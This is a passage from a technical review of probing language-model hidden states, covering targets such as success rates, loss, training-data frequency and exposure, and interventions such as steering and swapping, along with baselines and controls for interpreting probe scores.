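The linear probe clearly beats both text baselines in every row, so the hidden states contain information that the baselines don't get from the wording. The MLP beats the linear probe by at most 0.01 and usually does worse.

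The paper interprets the decline in the last three rows as a sign that success becomes harder to recover from the hidden state when the model reasons for longer, but the decline comes at least partly from a change in the target. The baselines decline too, even though they don't use the hidden state. From low to high effort, the correlation falls by 40% for word frequencies and by 31% for the linear probe. If the model solves nearly everything at high effort, the true success rates differ less, and the noise from only five samples per question matters more.

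The linear probe predicts how hard students find the same questions much better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. That label is the same for every model and doesn't depend on sampling. But predicting from the wording alone already gives 0.72 to 0.74, so the hidden state can add less than the high scores suggest.

On programming problems, the baselines come even closer to the probes. For the two Qwen coding models, word frequencies alone scored 0.86 and 0.84, while the linear probes scored 0.91 and 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, word frequencies scored slightly higher than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

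Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use the same kind of target in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for each correct answer. Subtracting a prompt's expected reward from the actual reward makes training less noisy, so they needed a way to estimate the expected reward with little compute. Their probe's inputs are averaged hidden states from the prompt and from the reasoning in one attempt, and three measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens. The target is the average reward of other attempts at the same prompt, so the probe can't score well by detecting whether the attempt it was given succeeded.

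With Qwen3-4B on maths problems, they compared ridge regression with seven MLPs:

| Probe | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.834 | 0.124 |
| MLP, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.778 | 0.154 |
| MLP, 9 layers of 512 units | 0.814 | 0.133 |
| MLP, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.801 | 0.117 |
| Other four MLPs | 0.754 to 0.780 | 0.123 to 0.128 |

No MLP matched ridge regression on correlation, although two had a slightly lower absolute error. Those two may have been better at predicting values very close to 0 or 1 without ranking the prompts any better. An MLP can compute the same function as a linear probe, so the lower correlations come from how the MLPs were fitted, not from a lack of information in the hidden state.

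The choice of input mattered more than the choice of probe. The prompt's hidden states alone gave a correlation of 0.569, and those from the reasoning gave 0.821. The reasoning helps a ridge regression because an attempt makes the difficulty of the problem much easier to estimate. An ideal predictor would need only the prompt, because the expected reward depends only on the prompt and one attempt adds no information about how independent attempts will turn out. The extra score therefore comes from usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues. Much of the gain doesn't require hidden states, since token uncertainty alone gave 0.780.

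### Entropy and loss

The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is an unsuitable target for a probe on the last layer, because the model calculates that distribution directly from the last hidden state h:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here norm rescales the hidden state, U is the model's fixed output matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The last hidden state therefore determines the entropy exactly, even in an untrained network. A large enough MLP could learn the formula and reach an R² close to 1, but we would learn nothing about the model beyond what its architecture guarantees. A linear probe might do poorly on the same state because the formula is nonlinear. Probing earlier layers is a better test, and so is predicting the average entropy of the next 50 tokens, which depends on text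 the model hasn't written yet.

The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the loss is high when the probability was low. If the model samples its own text from its predicted probabilities pᵢ, the expected loss is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and no probe can predict the loss with a lower expected squared error than the entropy does. On text written by people, the model's probabilities can be wrong in systematic ways, and a probe might detect where they are wrong.

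Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, looked for such a signal in Wikipedia text. A linear probe on GPT-2's hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the loss. Most of that came from the model's confidence:

| Quantities held constant | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.549 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.283 |
| The above and the length of the hidden-state vector | 0.282 |
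| The above and entropy | 0.196 |

Across 13 models, the first two controls removed 57.7% of the correlation on average. A probe for loss that lacks these controls mostly measures confidence, which is already available from the model's output. The remaining correlation of 0.196 suggests that GPT-2's middle layers contain some information about its errors that isn't in the output probabilities.

The signal is weak in some models. With the first two controls, it was only 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and about 0.10 in Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Pythia models of other shapes ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Nonlinear probes didn't close this gap. With the same training settings, an MLP with 64 hidden units did no better than the linear probe on six of eight models. With tuned settings, MLPs outperformed the linear probe on all eight, but by at most 0.067.

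### Targets that depend on later text

Some targets stay open even when they sound like facts about the text so far. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable. At each step t, the text so far determines the chance V(t) that a new continuation would reach the correct answer. They estimated it by sampling between 4 and 16 continuations. The chance can dip and then recover, so they take the best value from that step onwards:

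V*(t) = the highest V at step t or any later step of the same solution

The failing step is the first one where V* is 0.1 or less.

Suppose V(t) is 0.3, and the next step either finds a useful idea that raises the chance of success to 0.6 or makes a mistake that permanently reduces it to zero. V*(t) is at least 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, but the text up to step t is the same in both. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, in general, a function of the text so far can return V* exactly only if V* has no remaining variance given that text. This limit applies to every probe on the hidden states, whatever its size or training, though a probe can still estimate the average of V*.

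The paper does not measure this variance or use the result to explain its experiments, in which probes did poorly even with the whole solution available. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a probe that read complete solutions came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the number of steps. The probe did worse than this rule in all ten runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe tested was trained to estimate V, and it also did worse than the rule.

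Subhnil and colleagues suspect noisy labels, which seems likely. If the true chance of success at some step is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time, and four will all fail 41% of the time. A step the model could still recover from can then look hopeless, and the label can end up in the wrong place. Averaging five probes did beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step beyond the length of the solution. The score a perfect probe could reach against these labels is unknown.

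## Statistics of the prompt and statistics of training

An answer's length and correctness are not settled until the model has generated it, but other targets already have a definite value when the model finishes processing the prompt. Some are statistics of the prompt, such as the average of a list of numbers, which anyone can calculate from the text. Others are statistics of the training data, such as how often a name appeared in it. A probe can predict these only if they influenced the weights in a way that affects the hidden state, or if something in the prompt correlates with them.

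Statistics of the prompt and statistics of training need different controls. The prompt fully determines its own statistics, so the highest possible score is 1, and the main doubt is whether the model or the probe does the calculation. For a training statistic, the main doubt is whether the score reflects training at all. A name that looks unusual was probably rare in the training data too, so a probe could predict its rarity from spelling alone.

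### Sufficient statistics

The two sums in the meta-analysis task were sufficient statistics. A statistic s is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if the distribution of the data given s does not depend on θ.

Suppose the prompt is a list of n numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean μ. The probability of the list depends on

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σxᵢ² − 2μ Σxᵢ + nμ²

The first term doesn't involve μ, so the count n and the sum Σxᵢ are sufficient. The lists (2, 4, 3) and (1, 3, 5) both have a count of 3 and a sum of 9, so they support the same conclusions about μ. If μ comes from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate after either list is 9/(3 + 1) = 2.25. The sum alone isn't enough, because nine numbers that add up to 9 would give an estimate of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the variance is also unknown, the sum of squares matters too, and the two lists are no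 longer equivalent because their sums of squares are 29 and 35.

### Decoding a regression from the prompt

Linear regression has sufficient statistics of the same kind. The prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w · xᵢ for a weight vector w that the model has to infer. If the yᵢ also contain normal noise of a known size, everything the pairs reveal about w is in the matrix XᵀX and the moment vector XᵀY = Σyᵢxᵢ. The least-squares estimate combines them:

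w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

With one input per pair and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), XᵀX is 5, XᵀY is 10 and w is 2.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers to predict y for a new x from the pairs in the prompt. On noise-free data, the predictions closely matched those of least squares. They then froze a model trained on problems with four inputs and fitted probes for the moment vector and the least-squares weights. Both probes failed at the input layer. The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the same order as in the least-squares formula, which uses the moment vector to compute the weights.

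For both targets, an MLP probe with 512 hidden units beat a linear one. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the targets nonlinearly, but the MLP may have calculated them itself from simpler quantities, as in the Othello case.

Their probe also reads every position in the prompt, with a learned weight for each. The moment vector is a sum over examples, so the probe could compute it by adding up terms yᵢxᵢ that the model holds at separate positions. For the first four examples, the probe put most of its weight on the latest one, which is evidence against this. With more examples, it spread its weight evenly over the later positions. This is not a problem for w, because four noise-free examples normally determine w and every later position can hold the same vector. It is more of a concern for the moment vector, which changes with each new example.

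The control was a second transformer trained on problems in which w was always a vector of ones. This model can predict y by adding up the entries of x, without using the earlier pairs. When it was given prompts with random w, the probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately. This is a stronger control than an untrained network because it matches the first model in amount of training as well as in architecture and input format. The result makes it unlikely that just any trained transformer would preserve enough information for the probe to compute the moment vector itself. It doesn't show that the first model calculates XᵀY, because the second model didn't need to keep the y values either, and the probes may have done worse for that reason.

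*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to strings from randomly generated artificial languages. The MLP probes took a hidden state and a symbol and predicted how often that symbol had followed the most recent one or two symbols in the prompt. The probes had lower relative errors on transformers than on other architectures when the target was a frequency, but not when it was a raw count. This makes sense if the models mainly use the frequency to predict the next symbol.

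### What a good predictor has to encode

Least squares suggested which numbers to look for in a regression model. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) give a more general rule in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*. They call a statistic predictive sufficient if the next item has the same distribution given the statistic as given the whole sequence. A model's output layers calculate their prediction from the last hidden state, so if the predictions are perfect, that state must contain a predictive sufficient statistic.

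A researcher can use this rule to work out which number to expect before fitting any probe, but not what form the number will take. A hidden state that stored the whole sequence would also satisfy the rule.

Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 500 numbers. In one experiment, each list was drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Linear probes on the last hidden state recovered the mean and the precision (one divided by the variance) well on 1,000 new lists. The precision result is more interesting because the best output under the training loss is an estimate of the mean, which requires only the count and the sum.

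To test for memorisation, they tried to decode each of the first ten numbers from the tenth hidden state. They decoded the tenth number perfectly but the other nine with a lot of noise, while the mean and standard deviation of all ten were easy to decode. Even without memorisation, some accuracy on the nine is expected. About half the variance of a number lies between lists with their settings, so a predictor given only the mean of the ten would already reach an R² of about 0.55 on each. The paper plots the noise but doesn't compare it with this baseline.

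They also probed for the moments of the posterior distribution, meaning the averages of μ, μ² and higher powers given the data. Linear probes did less well on these, and a probe with a ReLU hidden layer fitted better, probably because it calculates the moments itself. If m and v are the mean and variance of the posterior for μ, then the average of μ² is m² + v. If the hidden state encodes m and v linearly, an MLP probe can square m, which a linear probe can't do. The better fit is therefore not evidence that the model represents the higher moments.

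A further test used data unlike the training data. For the normal distributions, the researchers moved the typical mean from 1 to 5 and increased the spread. For sequences of zeros and ones, they changed the average share of ones from 20% to 80%. The probes' predictions still followed the true statistics. This matters because a model could do well on familiar data by recognising typical lists, whereas using the sum and the count works for any list. The paper doesn't report whether the probes were refitted on the shifted data, which could hide a change in how the model encodes the statistic.

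Their most demanding comparison uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random and each state favours different symbols. An ideal predictor needs the probability of each possible next state. A probe for these probabilities had an accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 59.8% for the state on the single most likely path, which the model doesn't need. But the algorithm that finds this path also uses symbols that come later in the sequence. Once the next symbol is in the prompt, the accuracies are 86.5% for the updated probabilities and 80.8% for the most likely path. This gap is much smaller, and the scores varied by 4 and 7 points respectively (one standard deviation) across ten runs.

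### How much of the hidden state the statistic explains

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) fits the probe in both directions. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and has to finish at a given point. All paths that end there are equally likely, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left. If the walker has to return to the centre and is two squares to the right of it after six steps, the next step goes left with probability 0.33, right with 0.18, and up or down with 0.24 each, whatever the order of the first six steps.

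The study trained transformers with one or two layers on these paths until they reached the lowest possible loss. Linear probes then predicted x/t, y/t and log t, where (x, y) is the position after t steps, from the hidden state after the first attention sublayer, averaged over all paths to the same position and time. R² was between 0.85 and 0.99 on combinations of position and time that were not used for fitting. The averaging removes any trace of the order of the steps, so scores for single paths might be lower.

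The reverse regression predicts the hidden state from the three numbers. Its R² was between 0.86 and 0.99, so the hidden states contain little else, although they have many more than three dimensions. A high score for the probe alone wouldn't show this, as the random network described at the start illustrates. (Zhang and colleagues had also reconstructed hidden states from sufficient statistics, but with a nonlinear fit.)

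The study also explains why the model encodes x/t rather than x. The attention head gives nearly equal weight to all steps so far, so its output is roughly the average of the vectors for those steps. In the trained model, the vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. Opposite steps therefore cancel, leaving the average displacement, x/t.

An untrained head with even attention would also make x/t linearly decodable, because the average would contain the share of each kind of step. But that includes the share of horizontal steps, which is irrelevant to the walker's position. The opposite vectors remove this share, so the reverse regression is better evidence of learning than the probe score.

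Recurrent networks trained on the same paths reached the same loss, and linear probes recovered the same three numbers from them. However, reverse regressions, which predicted the hidden states from these numbers, explained only part of the hidden states. Optimal prediction therefore requires the hidden state to contain this information, but not to be dominated by it. The study, unlike that of Zhang and colleagues, did not test the models on shifted data, and it fitted and scored its reverse regressions on the same paths.

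In a large pretrained model, a near-perfect score for a prompt statistic can be hard to interpret. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) used ridge regression to predict the number of entities in a prompt from Qwen3-8B's hidden states, averaged over the entities:

| Layer | R², all examples | R², easy examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.949 |

The unexplained variance falls by a factor of about seven between the two layers in both columns, but the drop is obvious only for the easy examples. When all examples are scored together, the model's layers seem to add almost nothing. A floor based on prompt length would help to explain the high score at layer 0.

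### Correlates of a training statistic

Most of the probes for prompt statistics above are regressions with an exactly known target. Training statistics are harder to measure because researchers can count how often a name occurs only if the training data are public. The counts are also very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training data of the open model OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. The logarithm of the count is therefore a better target than the count itself, as with answer lengths.

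A probe could score well for several reasons other than a trace of training. The first is that the text alone may be enough to predict the statistic. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) approximates training frequency with a public word-frequency list, partly so that it can include models whose training data are secret. If the list is a good enough substitute for the real counts, it is also the baseline that a frequency probe has to beat.

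*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B answers questions about frequent entities more accurately. Any feature of the hidden state that reflects how well the model can answer, such as its confidence, will therefore also correlate with frequency.

Frequency and recency are also correlated. If an item's n mentions fall at random points in training, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through, which is halfway for a single mention and 90% of the way for nine. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts through pretraining, cautions that the apparent effect of a fact's frequency in its own results may partly reflect when the model first saw the fact.

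Finally, the size of the activations may differ between familiar and unfamiliar items, and a probe can use that difference without any more specific information.

### The order of training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger removed the first of these correlates in an experiment with six fine-tuning stages. They assigned 16,000 people to the stages and gave each person a random alias, so the text is unrelated to the stage. To confirm this, they tested probes on a model with no fine-tuning, on a model that saw all six datasets mixed together from the start, and with shuffled labels. The probes scored 50%, which is chance, in all three checks. The model without fine-tuning is a text baseline, because it processes the same aliases.

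The direction that orders the stages is the difference between the average hidden states for the first and last stages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning four times with different aliases. Each time, the six averages fell in the right order along a line, and the lines were nearly parallel across runs. They suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

These averages describe groups. The plane that best separates the six averages contains only 1.13% of the variance of the individual hidden states. For individual people, the probes are classifiers that distinguish two stages at a time. Their accuracy of over 90% for the first and last stages, on people left out of probe training, doesn't translate into an equally high R². Suppose the probe's output is normally distributed with the same spread in every stage, and the stages are evenly spaced. An accuracy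 of 90% for the first against the last then puts neighbouring stages half a standard deviation apart. A regression on the stage number would have an R² of about 0.43, and a classifier would tell neighbouring stages apart only 60% of the time. (The real spacing is uneven, and recent stages are easier to distinguish than early ones.)

It is less clear what the direction measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier datasets again, that dataset's average along the direction moved to the most recent end, so the direction does not measure when the model first saw an item. But after 30 further passes over all six datasets mixed together, which should have made them equally recent, the probe could still tell the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. Items the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones, and a direction fitted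 only to separate seen from unseen items also put the training stages in order. The direction could therefore reflect how strongly the model has retained an item, which usually declines with time.

This makes confidence the most important correlate to control, and they controlled it in some detail. In a model with two fine-tuning stages, they sorted the probe's training examples into bins by seven measures of the output, including its entropy. They then discarded examples until both stages were equally common in every bin, and trained a new probe on the rest. They did the same with six measures of the activations, including vector length. Each time, they compared the result with a probe trained on an equally small random sample:

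| Balanced measures | Effect on accuracy, compared with random sample |
|---|---|
| Six activation measures | Lower at 2 of the last 10 token positions |
| Seven output measures | Lower at the same two positions, by more |
| Confidence and diversity of 20 sampled continuations | Lower by a few points at most positions |

At one position, the vector lengths had the same distribution in both stages, and the probe still reached about 70%. Activation size and confidence therefore explain only a small part of the result. Bins that cover six or seven measures at once have to be coarse, so some differences may have remained. Measuring how well the model recalls each person's facts would test more directly whether the direction reflects retention.

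The signal also seems to depend on the person rather than on individual training examples. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each. Probes then identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy.

### Frequency in the training data

Encoding how common each token is helps a language model predict text, because common tokens need a higher probability by default. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the matrix that turns the last hidden state into predictions encodes the log of each token's average probability along a shared direction. Models learned the frequencies very early in training. Some models use the same matrix for their input embeddings, so a linear probe could find a token's frequency before the first layer.

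A regression from the current token's hidden state to its log frequency could score well even if the model stored nothing about frequency. The hidden state identifies the token, so the probe can learn a number for each common token that appears in both the training and test sets. Training the probe to predict a random number assigned to each token, as in Hewitt and Liang's control, would show how much of the score this explains. It would be better still to split the data by token, so that no token appears in both sets.

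Names and facts are a harder case than single tokens. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, predicted how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training data from how well a linear map approximates the model's computation, rather than by training a probe on hidden states. For each of 24 relations, such as "lead singer of", they used eight examples to construct a map from the subject's hidden state to the answer's. Their measurements included how often the map gives the same answer as the model, and how often editing the subject's hidden state with it produces a chosen different answer.

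These measures rise with frequency. In OLMo-7B, the success rate of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer occur together. The maps were nearly perfect for relations whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average, regardless of when in training they reached that number.

The final predictor is a random forest regression that averages 100 decision trees. Its inputs are these measures, the model's accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer. Merullo and colleagues scored it by how often its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count. They held out whole relations because terms in the same relation tend to have similar frequencies. About 70% of predictions for the answer's frequency were within a factor of ten. Without the linearity measures, the mean absolute error in natural logarithms rose from 2.1 to 4.2, so the typical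 error grew from a factor of 8 to a factor of 67.

The predictor also transferred between models with different training data, though unevenly. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten:

| Inputs | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity measures | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability and accuracy | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Always the mean frequency | 0.31 | 0.41 |

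Predictions of how often two terms occur together were barely better than predicting the mean. The inputs measure how the model handles a particular fact, which depends only partly on how often the term occurs. For example, "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

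The comparison with log-probability usefully controls for confidence. Merullo and colleagues did not compare their predictor with a public word-frequency list, which would probably do very well on terms like "Australia" and "Portuguese".

### Seen or unseen

The simplest training statistic is whether something appeared in the training data at all. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on invented biographies until it correctly answered every question in a sample of its training data. An MLP with layers of 256 and 128 units then used the hidden state at the end of a new question to classify whether the biographies it concerned were included in the fine-tuning, left out, or a mixture of both.

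The task has three classes, and accuracy was between 67% and 69%, compared with 40% for always naming one of the two larger classes. Accuracy differed widely between question types. In the basic version, the MLP was right on 81% of yes-or-no questions but only 47% of questions that asked for a fact.

The model's confidence could explain this pattern. The last hidden state of a yes-or-no question determines the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the probe has direct access to how confident the model is. An answer that states a fact may begin with a standard phrase, in which case the probabilities for its first token may not reflect the model's confidence in the fact. A yes-or-no question also contains a proposed fact, so the probe's input reflects more text.

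Suslov's controls don't show whether exposure can be predicted from the wording of the questions alone. One control leaves the MLP at its random initial weights, which shows only that the trained MLP learned something. Suslov also trained a text-only classifier, but to judge the model's responses, not to predict exposure. Running the same biographies through a model without fine-tuning, the type of control Krasheninnikov and colleagues used, would test whether the wording is enough.

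The three main studies of training statistics compare as follows:

| Study | Task | Word rarity | Confidence | Activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Classification | Removed by random aliases | Balanced, small effect | Balanced, small effect |
| Merullo and colleagues | Regression on derived measures | No text baseline | Used as a baseline | Not tested |
| Suslov | Classification | No text baseline | Not tested | Largely removed by normalising the input |

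None of them is a regression from hidden states to a number that the researchers set. Such a regression would be fairly easy to run with random aliases. A researcher could show each alias between 1 and 64 times during fine-tuning, and choose the time of the last exposure independently of that number. One probe would then predict the logarithm of the number of exposures and another the time of the last one, both on new aliases. Running the probes on the model before fine-tuning would show how well they score without any exposure to the aliases, and adding measures of confidence and recall to the baseline would show what the hidden state contributes beyond those measures. Since extra passes over a dataset moved its average towards the "recent" end in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the two probes might well rely largely on the same direction.

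## Whether the model uses the quantity

In addition to the probe's score, regressing the hidden state on the statistic shows how much of the variation in the hidden state the statistic accounts for. Changing its encoded value inside the model during a run shows whether the output depends on it.

### Why random networks score well

Untrained networks often give high probe scores, and a classical result on random features explains why. Each entry of a random network's hidden state is a feature ψ(x; ω), a function of the input x with randomly drawn parameters ω. An example is a cosine wave with a random frequency. A smooth enough target z equals an average over all the features the network might have drawn, each multiplied by a weight β that depends on the target:

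z(x) = E[β(ω) × ψ(x; ω)]

A network with d random features contains a random sample of the terms in this average. A linear probe that gives feature i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d therefore estimates z much as a poll estimates public opinion. Kutluozen and colleagues show that its expected squared error is at most

K²B² / d

where K is the largest value a feature can take and B² is the average of β², which is larger for more irregular targets. If K = 1, B = 3 and the target has a variance of 1, then 900 random features are enough for an expected R² of 0.99. The network doesn't need to have learned anything about the target.

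Many real targets are too irregular for this to happen at ordinary widths, so an untrained-network control is still informative. Kutluozen and colleagues used linear probes to find the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 on DINOv3, a trained image model with 768-dimensional hidden states. On the same architecture with random weights, it was 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probe's penalty.

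### How much of the hidden state the number explains

The reverse regression used on the grid-walker models gives a measure of prominence called reverse predictivity:

reverse R² = variance of the hidden state explained by the number / total variance of the hidden state

The reverse R² is the variance in the hidden state that the number explains, divided by the hidden state's total variance, with both variances summed over all entries. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them equals the number. A linear probe then predicts the number with an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.001.

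A linear regression of the hidden state on a single number can explain variation along only one direction. The reverse R² therefore can't exceed the share of the variance along the leading principal component, the direction in which the hidden state varies most. If that share is 5%, a reverse R² of 0.04 is 80% of the maximum.

In the two-number simulation described at the start, Kutluozen and colleagues also trained a network without the penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

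| Network | Linear probe's R² | Reverse R² | Maximum reverse R² | Leading components explained | Probe's R² outside its training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with penalty | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without penalty | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The weight penalty favors networks that represent the number along a direction with a lot of variance, because reading it from a direction with little variance takes large weights.

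The last two columns are the other diagnostics that Kutluozen and colleagues propose. Spectral concentration measures how well the numbers predict the leading principal components, rescaled to equal variance. The transfer test fits a probe on one range of data and scores it on another. Both separate random from trained networks well at small widths, but much less well at a width of 1,024. Dividing the reverse R² by its maximum also hides most of the difference here, since the random network then scores about 0.8. Both the raw value and the maximum are worth reporting.

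Prominence and decodability can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the linear probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger models probably represent more things besides position.

All three diagnostics are linear, so they give too low a score to a number that the model stores along a curve. If a hidden state contained only the evenly spaced circle of weekdays, the day number would have a reverse R² of 0.33. A simple remedy is to predict the hidden state from its average for each value of the number, or for each bin of values, which would give a reverse R² of 1 for the weekdays.

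### A small share can still matter

A later layer can make up for a weak signal with large weights. If one part of the hidden state shrinks to a tenth of its size and the weights that read it grow tenfold, the network computes the same function. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this to trained networks in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. The share of variance belonging to the chosen information fell by a factor of 20 to 100, but the probe's R² and the effect of swapping the information stayed the same.

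Further training can have a similar effect. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to predict sequences that depend on two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task that rewards knowledge of only one. In 172 runs, the unrewarded variable's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value. In 153 of those runs, the variable remained at least 90% as decodable as before.

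With a penalised probe, this shrinkage can look like a loss of information. When the researchers scaled the relevant part of an idealised hidden state to 3% of its size, the R² of an unpenalised linear probe stayed at 0.954, but that of ridge regression fell to 0.139. They therefore rescale all directions to equal variance and use no penalty when they test whether information is present.

A low reverse R² is therefore no evidence that the model ignores a number.

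### Removing, steering and swapping

Suppose a unit vector v is the direction that carries the number, and m is the average of v · h over many hidden states. Removal replaces each hidden state's own value along v with the average:

h′ = h − (v · h − m) v

Some studies set the component to zero instead. This can be a poor choice for a scalar, because zero may be an extreme value or one that never occurs.

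Removal can fail because other directions still carry the number. It can also change the output by damaging something else that lies along v. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the first problem a lack of completeness and the second a lack of selectivity. They edited BERT's information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and checked the result with probes trained on separate data. Methods that removed the information were far less reliable at every layer than methods that replaced it with the opposite value.

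Steering adds a multiple of v, as in the experiments on the denoising step and on answer length. It can show that the output moves in the expected direction, but adding a large enough multiple of almost any vector changes the output in some way.

Interchange, or swapping, makes a more precise prediction. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, then gives the base run the source's value along v:

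h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

If the base answer has 50 tokens left and the source answer has 200, the edited run should produce about 150 extra tokens. The value along v comes from a real run, so the edit is less likely to create a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces. The edit can still create one, because the rest of the hidden state comes from a different input.

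### Editing through an MLP probe

All three methods need a direction, and an MLP probe doesn't provide a single one. For the probe ŷ = v · ReLU(W h + c) + b, where v now stands for the output weights, the direction that raises the prediction fastest is the gradient

∂ŷ/∂h = sum of vⱼWⱼ over the active hidden units

where Wⱼ is row j of W. Different hidden states activate different units, so the gradient varies from one hidden state to another.

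Researchers can edit the hidden state by following the probe's gradient in small steps until the probe gives the value they want. Li and colleagues did this in the Othello model to change the colour of one disc at a time. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because each later layer partly restored the original board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is good evidence that the model uses the board state, because random damage would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular new position.

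Without such a specific prediction, an edit can change the probe's output as intended but barely change the value that later layers use. Suppose a hidden state contains a number twice, in an entry p that later layers use and an entry q that they ignore. Since p = q on all real data, a probe that computes 0.1p + 0.9q has an R² of 1. The smallest edit that raises its prediction by 1 adds 1.10 to q but only 0.12 to p, so the later layers receive about an eighth of the intended change. This can also happen with a linear probe, but an MLP has many more ways to combine entries that agree on real data and differ after an edit.

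Changing the hidden state along the probe's gradient can also mislead when the MLP computes its target from other encoded quantities. The earlier probe, for example, divides a token's position t by the answer's total length T. If the hidden state encodes both on the same scale, then at t = 50 and T = 100, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 along the gradient adds about 8 tokens to the position and subtracts about 4 from the total length. The model may then finish sooner because it uses the position or the length, even if it never computes the share.

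Canby and colleagues found that gradient edits through MLP probes were more reliable than linear edits in BERT's early and middle layers, and less reliable in later ones. However, they checked the edits with a separate probe, which would confirm the faulty edit in the example above if it also relied mostly on q. They also found that the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's output, which suggests that this fault wasn't widespread.

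*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which uses the same kind of edit, recommends limiting the size of the change and measuring the damage to other properties. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful edit may do more collateral damage, which makes a change in the output harder to interpret. Random edits of the same size are a useful comparison.

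### Other ways to choose the edit

It is often better to use the MLP probe only to test whether the number is decodable, and to choose the edit by another method.

If a number is stored along a curve, the researcher can add the difference between two bin averages, as in the steering of diffusion models. This edit follows the curve but includes everything else that differs between the bins. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two directions for detecting outdated facts. The difference between averages had absolute cosines of 0.09 to 0.60 with directions for correctness and uncertainty, compared with at most 0.08 for a trained probe's direction. When using averages, the researcher therefore needs to balance the bins on likely correlates, such as token type or prompt length, and compare the edit with random vectors of equal length.

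The Othello model shows why it helps to try a linear probe on the same information. Once the labels were relative to the player, the probe gave fixed directions, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that edits along them changed the model's behaviour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also replaced the layer-by-layer edits with an edit at a single layer.

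Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace without a probe, using an optimiser to look for directions along which swapping values between inputs changes the output as predicted. The optimiser may find an edit that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) have warned. The researcher should test the subspace on new pairs of inputs and check that the same search fails where it ought to, for example with shuffled source values.

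### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

A linear probe can predict well along a direction that has no effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to a lack of regularization. Along each principal component, a linear probe with penalty λ and n examples has the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

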